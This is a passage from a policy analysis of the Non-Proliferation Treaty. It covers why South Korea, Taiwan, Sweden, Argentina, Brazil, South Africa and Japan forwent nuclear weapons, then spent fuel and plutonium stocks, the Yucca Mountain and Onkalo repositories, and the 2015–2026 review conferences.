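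South Korea gave up the French plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. Historians disagree about how far pressure explains these decisions. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, argue that Park was willing to stop earlier but held out for compensation. President Ford had meanwhile assured him that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in South Korea. American officials suspected "an element of bluff" in the South Korean position, according to a document published by the National Security Archive. These accounts are compatible, since the threat to the reactors gave Park a reason to stop and Ford's promises made it less dangerous to do so.

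The treaty helped a little. Burr thinks inspectors would probably have noticed South Korea making plutonium, and to finish a bomb it would have had to leave the treaty and face a crisis with the United States, its protector. But the American demand that South Korea do no reprocessing at all went well beyond the treaty and, as Lodal and Elliott pointed out, was stricter than the export rules suppliers were then negotiating. They doubted that the restraint would last, because South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain. In 1982 South Korean scientists secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium, and in 2000 they enriched a little uranium, but the country did not resume a full weapons programme.

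Taiwan depended even more on the United States. It ratified the treaty in 1970. Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, and Taiwan soon lost its IAEA membership, although inspectors continued to visit. President Nixon's trip to Beijing in 1972 gave Taiwan reason to doubt American protection and Washington reason to worry about a Taiwanese bomb. In November 1972 American intelligence judged that Taiwan intended to develop the ability to build and test a bomb. Burr (2007) notes in *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* that Taiwan had bought a Canadian research reactor of the same model as India's CIRUS, which could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

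The United States confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978, and obtained a new promise each time. In 1976 the IAEA's head of safeguards found signs of secret reprocessing at the institute that ran the reactor, and Taiwan promised to stop all such activity. Within months, American experts and an IAEA inspector noticed more suspicious work there, and the United States then demanded that the institute redirect its research towards electricity. In 1978 American visitors suspected a secret enrichment programme. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that Washington was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". The United States also insisted that Taiwan dismantle its plutonium facilities and return separated plutonium it had received from America, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

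Taiwan tried again in the 1980s. The Diplomat's *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019) reports that Taiwan wanted latency, meaning the ability to build a bomb within a few months. This time the institute's deputy director, Chang Hsien-yi, had been informing the CIA, which got him out of Taiwan in January 1988. American officials then found a new hot cell, which the Taiwanese had not yet used to separate plutonium. By March Taiwan had stopped building a secret plutonium plant and shut down the reactor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). IAEA inspectors had supplied useful clues in the 1970s, but stopping Taiwan required the United States, which protected the island and could send its own inspection teams, and few countries depend so heavily on another.

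### Sweden

Sweden was neutral and had no formal ally to stop it from building a bomb. Its military research institute began studying nuclear weapons in 1945, and the government planned heavy-water reactors that would run on Swedish uranium and could also make plutonium for bombs. In the 1950s the supreme commander of the armed forces wanted nuclear weapons, but the governing Social Democrats were divided. The government put off the decision and officially allowed only research into protection against nuclear attack, though this research covered a good deal of weapon design.

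A nuclear bomb had become much less attractive to Sweden by the mid-1960s. Many officers had realised that it would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and a popular movement opposed it. The United States was offering enriched reactor fuel, for peaceful use only, at a price that made the Swedish reactor design look uneconomic. Despite Sweden's official neutrality, its planners privately expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in August 1968 and ended its weapons research over the next few years. In 2012 it sent its remaining 3.3 kg of separated plutonium to the United States.

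The treaty probably made Sweden's decision to forgo the bomb easier to defend and harder to reverse, though it did not cause the decision. Sweden could present its renunciation as a contribution to disarmament, and it gained the same promise from neighbours such as West Germany. Potter quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that the treaty can strengthen a country's domestic opponents of the bomb. Sweden fits that argument, although its opponents of the bomb were already winning.

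### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil rejected the treaty as discriminatory. Their military governments built up nuclear industries, and each watched the other's closely. In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant from West Germany. When the German enrichment method proved disappointing, Brazil's armed forces pursued their own methods in secret. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. Brazil's military had also dug a deep shaft in the Amazon that looked suitable for a nuclear test. It is still unclear whether either government ever decided to build a bomb.

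Civilian governments took office in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985, and they began to reassure each other before any treaty required it. Each president toured the other country's enrichment plant. In July 1991 the two countries agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, using the same kind of material accounting as the IAEA. An agreement signed that December brought in the IAEA, which takes part in inspections and draws its own conclusions.

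Through their joint agency, ABACC, Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear facilities. A rival's engineers have both the expertise and the motive to inspect thoroughly. The arrangement could fail if the two governments agreed to overlook each other's violations, which is one reason the IAEA is also involved. It also has less reach than an Additional Protocol, which neither country has accepted. Since 2011, exporters of enrichment technology have accepted ABACC membership as a temporary substitute for the protocol.

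Argentina joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, years after they had agreed with each other to forgo nuclear weapons. This timing supports the sceptics, because joining the treaty confirmed that earlier decision. The end of military rule and the need for foreign trade and credit seem to have mattered more than the treaty. Potter reports the political scientist Etel Solingen's finding that nuclear weapons programmes are less likely where the governing coalition favours an open economy. The treaty did contribute indirectly, since ABACC relied on inspection methods that the IAEA had developed largely for treaty members.

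### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In 1971 it began secret research on peaceful nuclear explosions for use in mining. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) places the switch to a weapons programme in 1974. Stumpf (1995), a South African official who chaired the committee that dismantled the bombs, puts the official change at about 1977. South African engineers developed their own enrichment method and completed the first device in November 1979. By 1989 they had built six, all of a simple type that fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Stumpf gives the cost as about $200 million over ten years, a small sum compared with the cost of Iraq's programme.

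South Africa's government feared an attack by Soviet-backed forces in Angola, where Cuba eventually had 50,000 soldiers, and its racial policies had left it isolated. According to Stumpf, it never intended to use the bombs in battle. It planned to keep the world unsure whether it had them, then to tell the United States privately if an invasion threatened, and to test one only if nobody came to help.

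The United States had less success using reactor fuel as leverage with South Africa than with South Korea. In 1976 it stopped supplying a South African research reactor that was under IAEA safeguards, and kept the payment it had already received. A 1978 American law requiring full-scope safeguards then held up fuel for South Africa's first nuclear power station. Stumpf believes these measures lost the United States the little influence it had and pushed his country towards the bomb. The IAEA's chronology does not fully support him, because it dates the decision to build weapons two years before the first cutoff. His claim about lost influence is more convincing, because South Africa's enrichment plant could make fuel for the research reactor as well as uranium for bombs, whereas South Korea had no such plant and still needed American and Canadian reactors.

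F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon decided to end the programme. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk was planning political reforms. Stumpf writes that joining the treaty had seemed worthless as long as South Africa's domestic policies kept it isolated, but offered clear advantages once other countries could see reform. Many outsiders suspect that the white government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress, a motive Stumpf does not mention.

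South Africa began taking its bombs apart in July 1990. It joined the treaty on 10 July 1991 and had returned the last of the bomb uranium to civilian control by 6 September, ten days before IAEA safeguards took effect. De Klerk revealed the programme only in March 1993, after the government had destroyed most of its weapon documents. Stumpf argues that the treaty did not require an earlier admission because it applies only from the date a country joins.

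Inspectors nevertheless had to establish that South Africa had not kept any bomb material. They started from a simple balance:

uranium-235 fed into the plant = uranium-235 in enriched product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

The depleted uranium was the main difficulty in checking South Africa's uranium accounts. It filled more than 270 cylinders, which contained far more uranium-235 than the bomb material. The South Africans had not measured it precisely because it was worth so little, and an error of a few percent could have hidden enough uranium-235 for a bomb. The first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy. Inspectors then examined thousands of operating records, including records of shutdowns and of chemical losses specific to the South African process, and worked out how much highly enriched uranium the plant could have made.

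By September 1993 the IAEA had carried out 22 inspection missions in South Africa and found it "reasonable to conclude" that production matched the declared amount. Inspectors also compared the identification numbers on surviving bomb parts with logbooks, and watched as the country blocked two test shafts in the Kalahari with sand and concrete.

This was not proof, and it depended on unusual cooperation. South Africa invited inspectors to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", while North Korea was refusing to let them see two suspected waste stores. The treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to end its isolation and inspectors who could vouch for its disarmament, but the country disarmed for political reasons. It kept the uranium from its bombs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that South Africa placed all its enriched uranium under safeguards, and in August 2024 a minister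 confirmed that the country still had highly enriched uranium, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa still owns highly enriched uranium, report says* (2024).

### Japan's latency

Japan could probably build a nuclear weapon more easily than any other country that does not have one. It has an enrichment plant, a large stock of separated plutonium, and rockets that engineers could adapt as missiles. Estimates of how long it would need range from several months to several years. In the late 1960s the government secretly commissioned studies of the option. The studies advised against it on the grounds that a bomb would isolate Japan, alarm its neighbours, and do little to protect a small, crowded country. In 1967 the prime minister had already announced that Japan would not possess nuclear weapons, make them or allow them on its territory. Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but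 took six years to ratify it.

The usual explanation for Japan's restraint is American protection. Potter reports that Solingen found little connection between how reliable that protection seemed and how interested Japan was in a bomb. He also describes Maria Rost Rublee's argument that joining the treaty created organisations, with their own officials and budgets, that had a stake in Japan remaining non-nuclear. In her account, the treaty gradually changed what Japanese governments wanted after Japan joined.

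Japan is able to build a nuclear bomb but has gone half a century under inspection without doing so, which is a success by the treaty's standard. It has also had an Additional Protocol since 1999. Some analysts think Japan has only postponed the decision. If it did decide to build a bomb, inspectors would probably detect the diversion of material quickly, but other governments might then have only months to respond.

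Japan's example also affects what other countries ask for. South Korea cited it in 1975, and it helps Iran's argument for enrichment. Other governments tolerate Japan's capacity to build a bomb because they trust its intentions, but the treaty gives every non-nuclear-weapon member the same rights, whether or not other governments trust it.

### New debates among American allies

Ukraine's experience has influenced recent debates. When the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were left with Soviet nuclear weapons, and all three gave them up and joined the treaty. Potter found that the treaty was only a secondary factor in these decisions. Ukraine feared economic collapse and a breakaway Crimea more than invasion, and it needed foreign money. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale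 invasion in 2022. Ukraine never had independent control over launching the weapons, so it is doubtful that keeping them would have protected it. As with Libya, other governments may care less about that detail than about the attacks that followed disarmament.

About three quarters of South Koreans supported having nuclear weapons in a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul. Supporters point to North Korea's growing arsenal and doubt that an American president would risk an American city to defend Seoul. Opponents reply that leaving the treaty could bring sanctions, endanger the alliance with the United States and cut off imported fuel for the reactors that supply about 30 percent of the country's electricity. President Lee Jae-myung has rejected a South Korean bomb.

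South Korea may still move closer to a bomb. In November 2025 the United States agreed to support a process leading to South Korean enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea has civilian reasons to want enrichment and reprocessing, including a shortage of storage for spent fuel. But it would also gain the kind of plant that the Ford administration worked hard to deny it. Burr cites decade-old South Korean estimates that the country would need only six to nine months to make a device it could test.

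Japan's debate is more cautious. In December 2025, Japanese media reported that a security official in Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's office had said Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The government responded that its non-nuclear policy had not changed.

Europeans are discussing whether France and Britain could replace American protection far more than they are discussing new national arsenals. In March 2025, after President Trump cast doubt on the American commitment to NATO, President Emmanuel Macron offered to discuss extending the protection of France's nuclear weapons to its allies. A year later he announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and give European partners a role in its nuclear exercises. Germany has joined these talks while ruling out a bomb of its own. Poland has been less definite, and its prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country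 should pursue the most modern capabilities, including ones related to nuclear weapons.

A French guarantee is compatible with the treaty as long as France keeps control of the weapons, and it might reduce the demand for new arsenals. But France and Britain have only about 500 warheads between them, and each government would have to convince its allies that it would take the risk they fear Washington might not take.

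Earlier predictions of a rush to the bomb have been wrong. A study of 13 countries that Potter described in 2010 found a low risk of new nuclear states over the following decade, even if Iran left the treaty. No new nuclear state has appeared since. But American pressure and protection did much to stop South Korea and Taiwan from building the bomb, and doubts about that protection are now a main reason allies are discussing it. Washington can still threaten to withhold fuel and technology, but it may find it harder to reassure allies as Ford reassured Park.

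## Spent fuel and radioactive waste

The Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its members help with nuclear energy, but none of its eleven articles mentions spent fuel or nuclear waste. The treaty does not require a country that sells a reactor to take back the used fuel or to ask where the buyer will put it. This seemed a minor omission in 1968 because most nuclear engineers expected operators to reprocess their spent fuel and use the plutonium in breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. But uranium turned out to be plentiful, and breeders were expensive and often broke down. Most spent fuel has therefore stayed in storage, usually at or near the power station that used it.

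### How much there is and how long it stays dangerous

By June 2026 the world's reactors had discharged 447,758 tonnes of spent fuel, according to IAEA figures in Nuclear News' *IAEA releases interactive tool on global spent nuclear fuel* (2026). Operators had reprocessed about 126,000 tonnes and were storing the other 322,000. About 265,000 tonnes were in storage at the end of 2016, according to the IAEA's *Status and Trends in Spent Fuel and Radioactive Waste Management*, though the two totals do not cover exactly the same countries. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said reactors add about 10,000 tonnes a year.

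Fuel fresh from a reactor needs cooling, so operators first keep it in pools of water, which also block the radiation. After some years they can move it to dry steel or concrete containers. The types of dry storage listed by Nuclear Engineering International hold about 139,000 tonnes in total, or 43 percent of the fuel in storage, compared with about 30 percent at the end of 2019. Most storage systems were designed to last 20 to 50 years, so operators now have to inspect the older ones and renew their licences.

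Spent fuel takes up little space compared with other radioactive waste, such as contaminated clothing and scrap from old reactors. By volume, more than 98 percent of the world's solid radioactive waste is low-level or very low-level, and countries have already disposed of most of it. The remaining 2 percent or so contains about 98 percent of the radioactivity.

How long the danger lasts depends on which substance in the fuel is responsible. Each radioactive isotope decays at a fixed rate, described by its half-life:

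share remaining = 2^(−years ÷ half-life)

Caesium-137, which causes much of the intense radiation in the first centuries, has a half-life of about 30 years, so only about a thousandth of it is left after 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,100 years, so 99 percent of it remains after 300 years and about 6 percent after 100,000 years. A person standing next to unshielded fuel soon after it was removed from a reactor would receive a fatal dose within minutes. Fuel that is thousands of years old would mainly harm people who inhaled particles of it or swallowed them, for example in contaminated groundwater. Repository designers therefore try to keep water away from the fuel for at least 100,000 years.

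### Why waste is also a weapons problem

Plutonium makes up about 1 percent of ordinary spent fuel, and less of the fuel from some types of reactor. The fuel now in storage contains well over 2,000 tonnes of it, or more than 250,000 of the IAEA's "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms each. At first, radiation from caesium in the fuel protects the plutonium, because nobody can handle the fuel without heavy shielding. That protection fades over a century or two, while the plutonium hardly decays, so old fuel is easier to reprocess than new fuel. For this reason, the IAEA keeps safeguards on spent fuel even after a country buries it.

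Separated plutonium is a more immediate risk. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates in *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) that the world had about 570 tonnes of it at the start of 2025, including about 140 tonnes in weapons or available for them. Governments declared 379 tonnes as civilian, about 5 tonnes more than a year earlier, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Five countries own nearly all of this civilian stock, which equals about 47,000 significant quantities of 8 kg each.

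| Owner | Declared civilian plutonium, end of 2024 | Significant quantities | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 116.8 tonnes | 14,600 | Has stopped reprocessing and plans to turn the stock into a solid waste form |
| France | 99.3 tonnes | 12,400 | Still reprocesses, and its stock grew by 3 tonnes in a year |
| Russia | 66.1 tonnes | 8,300 | Still reprocesses and uses some plutonium in breeder reactors |
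| United States | 49.4 tonnes | 6,200 | Mostly surplus from the weapons programme, much of it probably still in weapon parts |
| Japan | 44.4 tonnes | 5,600 | Keeps 8.6 tonnes at home and the rest in Britain and France |

According to *Cap and Eliminate Civil Stockpiles of Separated Plutonium*, by the American nuclear security group NTI, the stockpile has grown by 55 tonnes since 2012, mainly because of commercial reprocessing. Only about 146 of the 379 tonnes are under international safeguards, because most of the plutonium belongs to nuclear-weapon states, which the treaty does not oblige to accept inspections.

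This plutonium stock has so far done little to spread weapons to new countries. Countries without nuclear weapons own only about 47 tonnes, all of it under safeguards, and nearly all of that is Japan's. In the nuclear-weapon states, the dangers are theft and a return to military use. The United States and Russia each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from their weapons programmes, but Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 and formally ended its participation in October 2025. France has said that it will make new weapons, if necessary, from plutonium and uranium left over from its larger Cold War arsenal.

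### Japan's reprocessing plant and the new American plans

Japan started building a large reprocessing plant in the northern village of Rokkasho in 1993. The plant could separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, or 1,000 significant quantities, but the operator has postponed its completion more than 25 times. Japan recovered no plutonium by reprocessing in 2025, according to JAIF, the country's nuclear industry association. If Rokkasho opens, Japan's plutonium stock will grow unless its reactors use the plutonium as quickly as the plant separates it. The government has promised to limit reprocessing to what the reactors need.

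Waste is one of the main reasons Japan keeps the Rokkasho reprocessing project going. Power stations have sent spent fuel there for years, and in 1998 the operator promised the local authorities that it would remove this fuel if reprocessing became impracticable. Cancelling the plant could therefore send the fuel back to power stations whose pools are filling up. Japan also has no site for the high-level waste that reprocessing would leave (nuclear-news, *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain*, 2026). The same article reports that the government wants to replace up to five reactors by the 2040s and up to 14 by the 2050s, which would produce more spent fuel.

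The United States gave up commercial reprocessing in 1977, partly to persuade other countries to do the same after India's test. President Reagan lifted the ban four years later, but no company expected reprocessing to be profitable. The Trump administration is now trying to revive interest in plutonium fuel. In May 2025 an executive order stopped a programme that diluted surplus weapon plutonium and buried it in New Mexico. The government plans to offer the material to companies as fuel for advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) described this plutonium as a potential "national energy asset" and said that negotiations with industry were well advanced. In November it chose eight projects to share up to $50 million for research on fuel made from plutonium and other elements heavier than uranium, according to World Nuclear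 News' *Next-generation fuel projects get US federal funding* (2026).

Supporters of reprocessing argue that spent fuel still contains most of its potential energy and that recycling it reduces the amount of waste a repository must hold. The reduction is smaller than it sounds, because reprocessing produces high-level waste that also needs deep burial. In the 1970s the United States told South Korea and Taiwan that they had no need to reprocess. An American plant would not create a new nuclear-armed state, but it would make that argument harder to use with allies.

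### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the American government responsible for disposing of spent fuel from power stations. Utilities started paying a fee of a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour in 1983 and passed it on to their customers. In return, the government had to start taking the fuel by 31 January 1998. The Department of Energy first compared nine possible sites. In 1987 Congress told it to study only Yucca Mountain, a ridge in the Nevada desert (Congressional Research Service, *Civilian Nuclear Waste Disposal*, 2021). Nevada had no nuclear power stations and little influence in Congress. Its governor vetoed the site in 2002, as the law allowed, and Congress overrode the veto.

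The department applied for a licence in June 2008, ten years after it should have started taking fuel. President Obama, who had promised Nevadans that he would stop the project, moved to end it the following year. His administration called the site unworkable but did not say it was unsafe. The staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American safety regulator, had concluded by 2015 that the design met nearly all the requirements. The main exceptions were land and water rights, which the department did not have. The staff's conclusion did not amount to a licence, however, and the commission suspended the hearings before ruling on more than 200 objections filed by Nevada.

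Americans have paid for the failure twice, through the fee and through their taxes. The fee brought in about $750 million a year. By 2009 the government had spent $7.3 billion of it, mostly on analyses and early design work, according to the Congressional Budget Office. A court suspended the fee in May 2014, when the fund held $31 billion, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tiny nuclear waste fee added up to billions* (2014) reported. Utilities had also sued the government for the cost of storing fuel that it should have collected, and taxpayers cover these damages separately from the fee.

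The damages rose from $565 million in July 2009, according to testimony by a CBO official (Cawley 2009), to $5.3 billion by December 2015 (Cawley 2015). *America’s Nuclear Renaissance Deserves a Fuel Policy to Match*, an opinion article in favour of nuclear power in C3 News Magazine, gives a more recent total of over $10.6 billion and an eventual cost of up to $39.2 billion. It says the bill grows by about $2 million a day. That is about $730 million a year, nearly as much as the fee used to bring in.

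Yucca Mountain is still the only site the law authorises for a repository, but Congress provides no money to build one there, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Reviving the project would not be enough, because the law limits the first repository to 70,000 tonnes until a second one opens, and the United States already has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel. That amount could nearly double, according to *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026).

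In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to volunteer to host "Nuclear Lifecycle Innovation Campuses", which could include storage and disposal sites as well as fuel plants. Five states in the South and West were still under consideration in July, according to *5 states advance in Energy Department's high-stakes nuclear fuel disposal program* (Camacho, 2026). The White House also wants Congress to change the law so that the department can make agreements with willing states, according to a document described in *Leaked document reveals White House nuclear waste plan* (Northey and Camacho, 2026).

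### Onkalo

Finland used to send some of its spent fuel to the Soviet Union, and later to Russia, under the contract for its two Soviet-designed reactors. A 1994 law ended the exports and banned imports of nuclear waste, so Finland had to dispose of its own fuel. Finnish law gave the host municipality a veto over a repository, which parliament could not override. Eurajoki, on the west coast, already had two reactors on the island of Olkiluoto and received substantial tax revenue from them. Its council voted for the repository in 2000, and parliament approved the decision the next year.

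Construction of the Onkalo repository began in 2004, and the Finnish government granted it an operating licence on 22 October 2026. This was the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). The licence runs until the end of 2070. Posiva, which built Onkalo, belongs to the two utilities that own Finland's reactors, and Demokraatti's *Posivalle vihreää valoa* (2026) reports that they are responsible for the funding.

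Posiva will seal the fuel in iron canisters with a thick copper shell and place them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres down, in rock 1.9 billion years old. Clay around each canister swells when wet, which slows the movement of water and cushions the canister if the rock shifts. If a canister leaks, the clay and rock should hold back most of the radioactive material. Onkalo has room for 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to Joule Post's *Finland Licensed the World's First Deep Geological Repository in October 2026* (2026).

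No fuel is underground yet. Joule Post expects disposal to begin in the first half of 2027, but EconoTimes' *Finland Grants First Operating License for Permanent Spent-Fuel Site* (2026) notes that the regulator must first approve the final tests and that Posiva has not set an opening date. Sweden, which developed the copper canister, began building a similar repository at Forsmark in January 2025.

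Many experts describe disposal as technically solved and politically blocked. The IAEA's status report largely agrees, saying that "internationally accepted technical solutions exist" and that the main remaining difficulties include public acceptance and funding. Yucca Mountain supports the political claim, since Congress chose the site and a president stopped it, both largely for political reasons. The technical claim is less certain. Some Swedish corrosion researchers argued that copper could corrode faster than the designers assumed, even without oxygen, and in 2018 a Swedish court asked for more evidence on the canisters before the government approved Forsmark. Nobody can test a canister for 100,000 years, so the safety case depends on models, laboratory experiments and evidence from old rocks and metals. Finland's regulator and its outside experts spent more than 250 person-years checking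 the project, according to Xinhua's *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository* (2026). That is good reason for confidence, but "solved" still seems slightly too strong because no country has used the method.

Finland's success may also be hard to copy. Finland has only five reactors, while the United States already has almost fifteen times as much spent fuel as Onkalo can hold. Local consent is also more complicated in a federal country, where a volunteer town may not be enough if the state government objects. The county around Yucca Mountain supported the repository because it wanted the jobs and money, but the state of Nevada fought it for decades.

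### Peer review, returned fuel and shared repositories

In 1997 governments adopted the Joint Convention, a treaty on the safe handling of spent fuel and radioactive waste. It took effect in 2001 and had 83 parties by March 2020. Each party reports every three years on how it manages its waste, and the other parties read the report, send questions and discuss it at a review meeting. The convention covers military waste only if a government declares it or transfers it permanently to a civilian programme.

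The Joint Convention has no inspectors, no penalties and no deadline for opening a repository, so the United States can belong to it without having a repository for its spent fuel. Members' national reports are still useful because they are the main source for the IAEA's world totals of spent fuel and waste, which nobody could have compiled reliably in 1968. Peer review probably suits this subject, since most governments want to manage their waste well but lack money or public support. It would be much less useful against a government that was hiding something. The European Union went further in 2011 and required each member to have a national programme that extends through disposal.

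The treaty also lets suppliers decide whether to take fuel back. They have mostly taken it back from research reactors, because many of the reactors they exported under Atoms for Peace and its Soviet equivalent came to use weapon-grade uranium. The United States resumed accepting such fuel in 1996. Russia, with American money and IAEA help, has taken back more than two tonnes of highly enriched uranium from over a dozen countries since 2002. These programmes removed bomb material from places with weak security and solved a waste problem for the reactors' owners. They were manageable because research reactors use little fuel.

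Taking back fuel from power reactors is much harder, because the supplier has to accept hundreds of tonnes and explain this to its voters. Russia is the main supplier that does take it back. Iran agreed in 2005 to return spent fuel from the Bushehr reactor to Russia, which denies Iran a source of plutonium. France and Britain reprocessed foreign fuel for decades but required their customers to take the waste home. This business is shrinking as reprocessing plants close.

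A shared repository would make sense for countries with one or two reactors, since much of the cost is the same however little fuel goes in. It could also reduce the risk of proliferation by putting plutonium in fewer places and giving countries one less reason to reprocess. In the late 1990s the company Pangea proposed one in Western Australia, and the state's parliament passed a law against it. In 2016 an official inquiry in South Australia recommended importing 138,000 tonnes of spent fuel and estimated large profits. The state government put the idea to a jury of more than 300 citizens. Two thirds of them rejected it, and the government later dropped the plan. European countries have discussed sharing a repository for two decades without choosing a host. Nuclear Engineering International reports that cooperation is still mostly about technology and that most nuclear countries expect to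 bury their waste at home. Finland's ban on waste imports probably helped to win consent for Onkalo, which suggests why a shared site is so hard to find.

### Whether the treaty caused the problem

The location of the world's spent fuel does not support some critics' claim that the treaty's promise of nuclear energy led to the waste. The United States has discharged 21 percent of the world's spent fuel, and its first commercial power station opened in 1957. Within the European Union in 2016, when Britain was still a member, France, Germany and Britain had the largest shares, according to *The World Nuclear Waste Report 2019* (2019). France did not join the treaty until 1992, when it was already getting about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. Canada and the Soviet Union also developed their own reactors before the treaty opened for signature in 1968. These countries wanted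 electricity, energy independence and in some cases plutonium, and would have built reactors without Article IV.

The treaty may have added to the waste in countries that imported their reactors later. South Korea ratified it in 1975 largely so that Canada would sell it a power reactor, and it is now short of storage space. The treaty's effect is uncertain even there, because South Korea had bought an American reactor before ratifying.

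A fairer criticism is that the treaty's drafters did not link help with reactors to a plan for the spent fuel. They could have required suppliers to take the fuel back, or buyers to set money aside for disposal. Suppliers competing for orders would have resisted the first condition, and developing countries would have seen the second as another burden. The omission matters most for countries with small nuclear programmes. The treaty entitles them to seek a reactor on the same terms as anyone else, but they may never have enough spent fuel to justify a repository of their own, or enough money to build one.

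## The review conferences: disarmament promises and rules that are hard to change

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could in principle add a rule on spent fuel, or close any other gap that has appeared since 1968. They can amend the treaty, or agree on further steps at the conferences they hold every five years to review how it is working. They have never amended it, and the last three conferences ended without an agreed document.

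### Why nobody amends the treaty

Under Article VIII, in the text published by UNODA, any member may propose an amendment, and a third of the members can call a conference to consider it. Approval takes a majority of all members, or 96 of the present 191. That majority must include all five nuclear-weapon states and every other treaty member that sits on the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors at the time. More than 30 governments can therefore each block an amendment at the vote, and again afterwards, because all of them must also ratify it before it takes effect. Even then, it binds only the countries that ratify it, so a government could avoid a new inspection duty by not ratifying.

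These rules protect countries that gave up nuclear weapons by preventing a majority from later changing the terms they accepted. They also preserve obsolete provisions such as Article V, which still promises members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions decades after the nuclear powers stopped offering them.

Review conferences are easier to convene, but their decisions are political commitments and do not change the treaty. Article VIII does not require consensus, but members decide that way because a majority decision would mean little to the states that voted against it. Any one of the 191 members can therefore block a final document.

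### The permanent extension of 1995

Article X of the treaty provided that after 25 years a conference would decide, by majority, whether to continue it indefinitely or for a limited period. This gave the countries without nuclear weapons some bargaining power. If they had extended the treaty for only ten years, for example, they could have threatened to let it lapse unless the five nuclear powers disarmed faster.

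The treaty's members gave up that power on 11 May 1995. According to Rauf and Johnson, two analysts of the conference, 174 of the 178 members approved an indefinite extension without a vote. They also adopted a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process. The decisions were "interlinked but not conditional". The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, describes the package as "politically binding". The United States, Britain and Russia also sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The resolution helped win over the Arab states.

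The extension was permanent, but the nuclear powers faced no penalty if they failed to keep the promises they had made in exchange for it. Members later tried to make up for this by agreeing on more detailed promises, adopting thirteen steps towards disarmament in 2000 and a plan with 64 actions in 2010. The 2010 conference met a few weeks after the United States and Russia signed New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons, so disarmament seemed to be making progress.

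| Promise | Year | What had happened by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty banning all nuclear tests, by 1996 | 1995 | Negotiators finished it in 1996, but it is not in force because nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, have not ratified it |
| A ban on producing fissile material for weapons | 1995 | No treaty exists |
| A Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | 1995 | No such zone exists, and a conference on it that members planned in 2010 for 2012 did not take place |
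| An "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals | 2000 | All five still have nuclear weapons, and China is expanding its arsenal quickly |

The test ban has had more effect than its legal status suggests, because only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

### The failures of 2015 and 2022

The 2015 conference failed over an issue left unresolved in 1995. Flatoff and Kimball (2026) recall in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* that the United States blocked the final document over a proposal for a conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that Russia was the only country to block agreement that year, whereas several were prepared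 to in 2026.

### How the 2026 draft shrank

The president of the 2026 conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a 13-page first draft early to leave time for bargaining. The fifth and last draft, which he issued at midnight as the final day began, was eight pages long. He had given up looking for compromise wording on several disputes and dropped them. The deleted paragraphs included one on North Korea's weapons programme and another that mentioned the IAEA's five safety principles for Zaporizhzhia. Flatoff and Kimball attribute both deletions to apparent Russian objections, and report that Japan, South Korea and some European countries were very unhappy about them.

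One paragraph was still in brackets because members had not agreed on it. It called for compliance with safeguards and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Article II already forbids Iran to acquire nuclear weapons while it is a member, so the sentence would have added little in law. It would mainly have singled out one country. The word "never" is also hard to reconcile with members' right to withdraw from the treaty.

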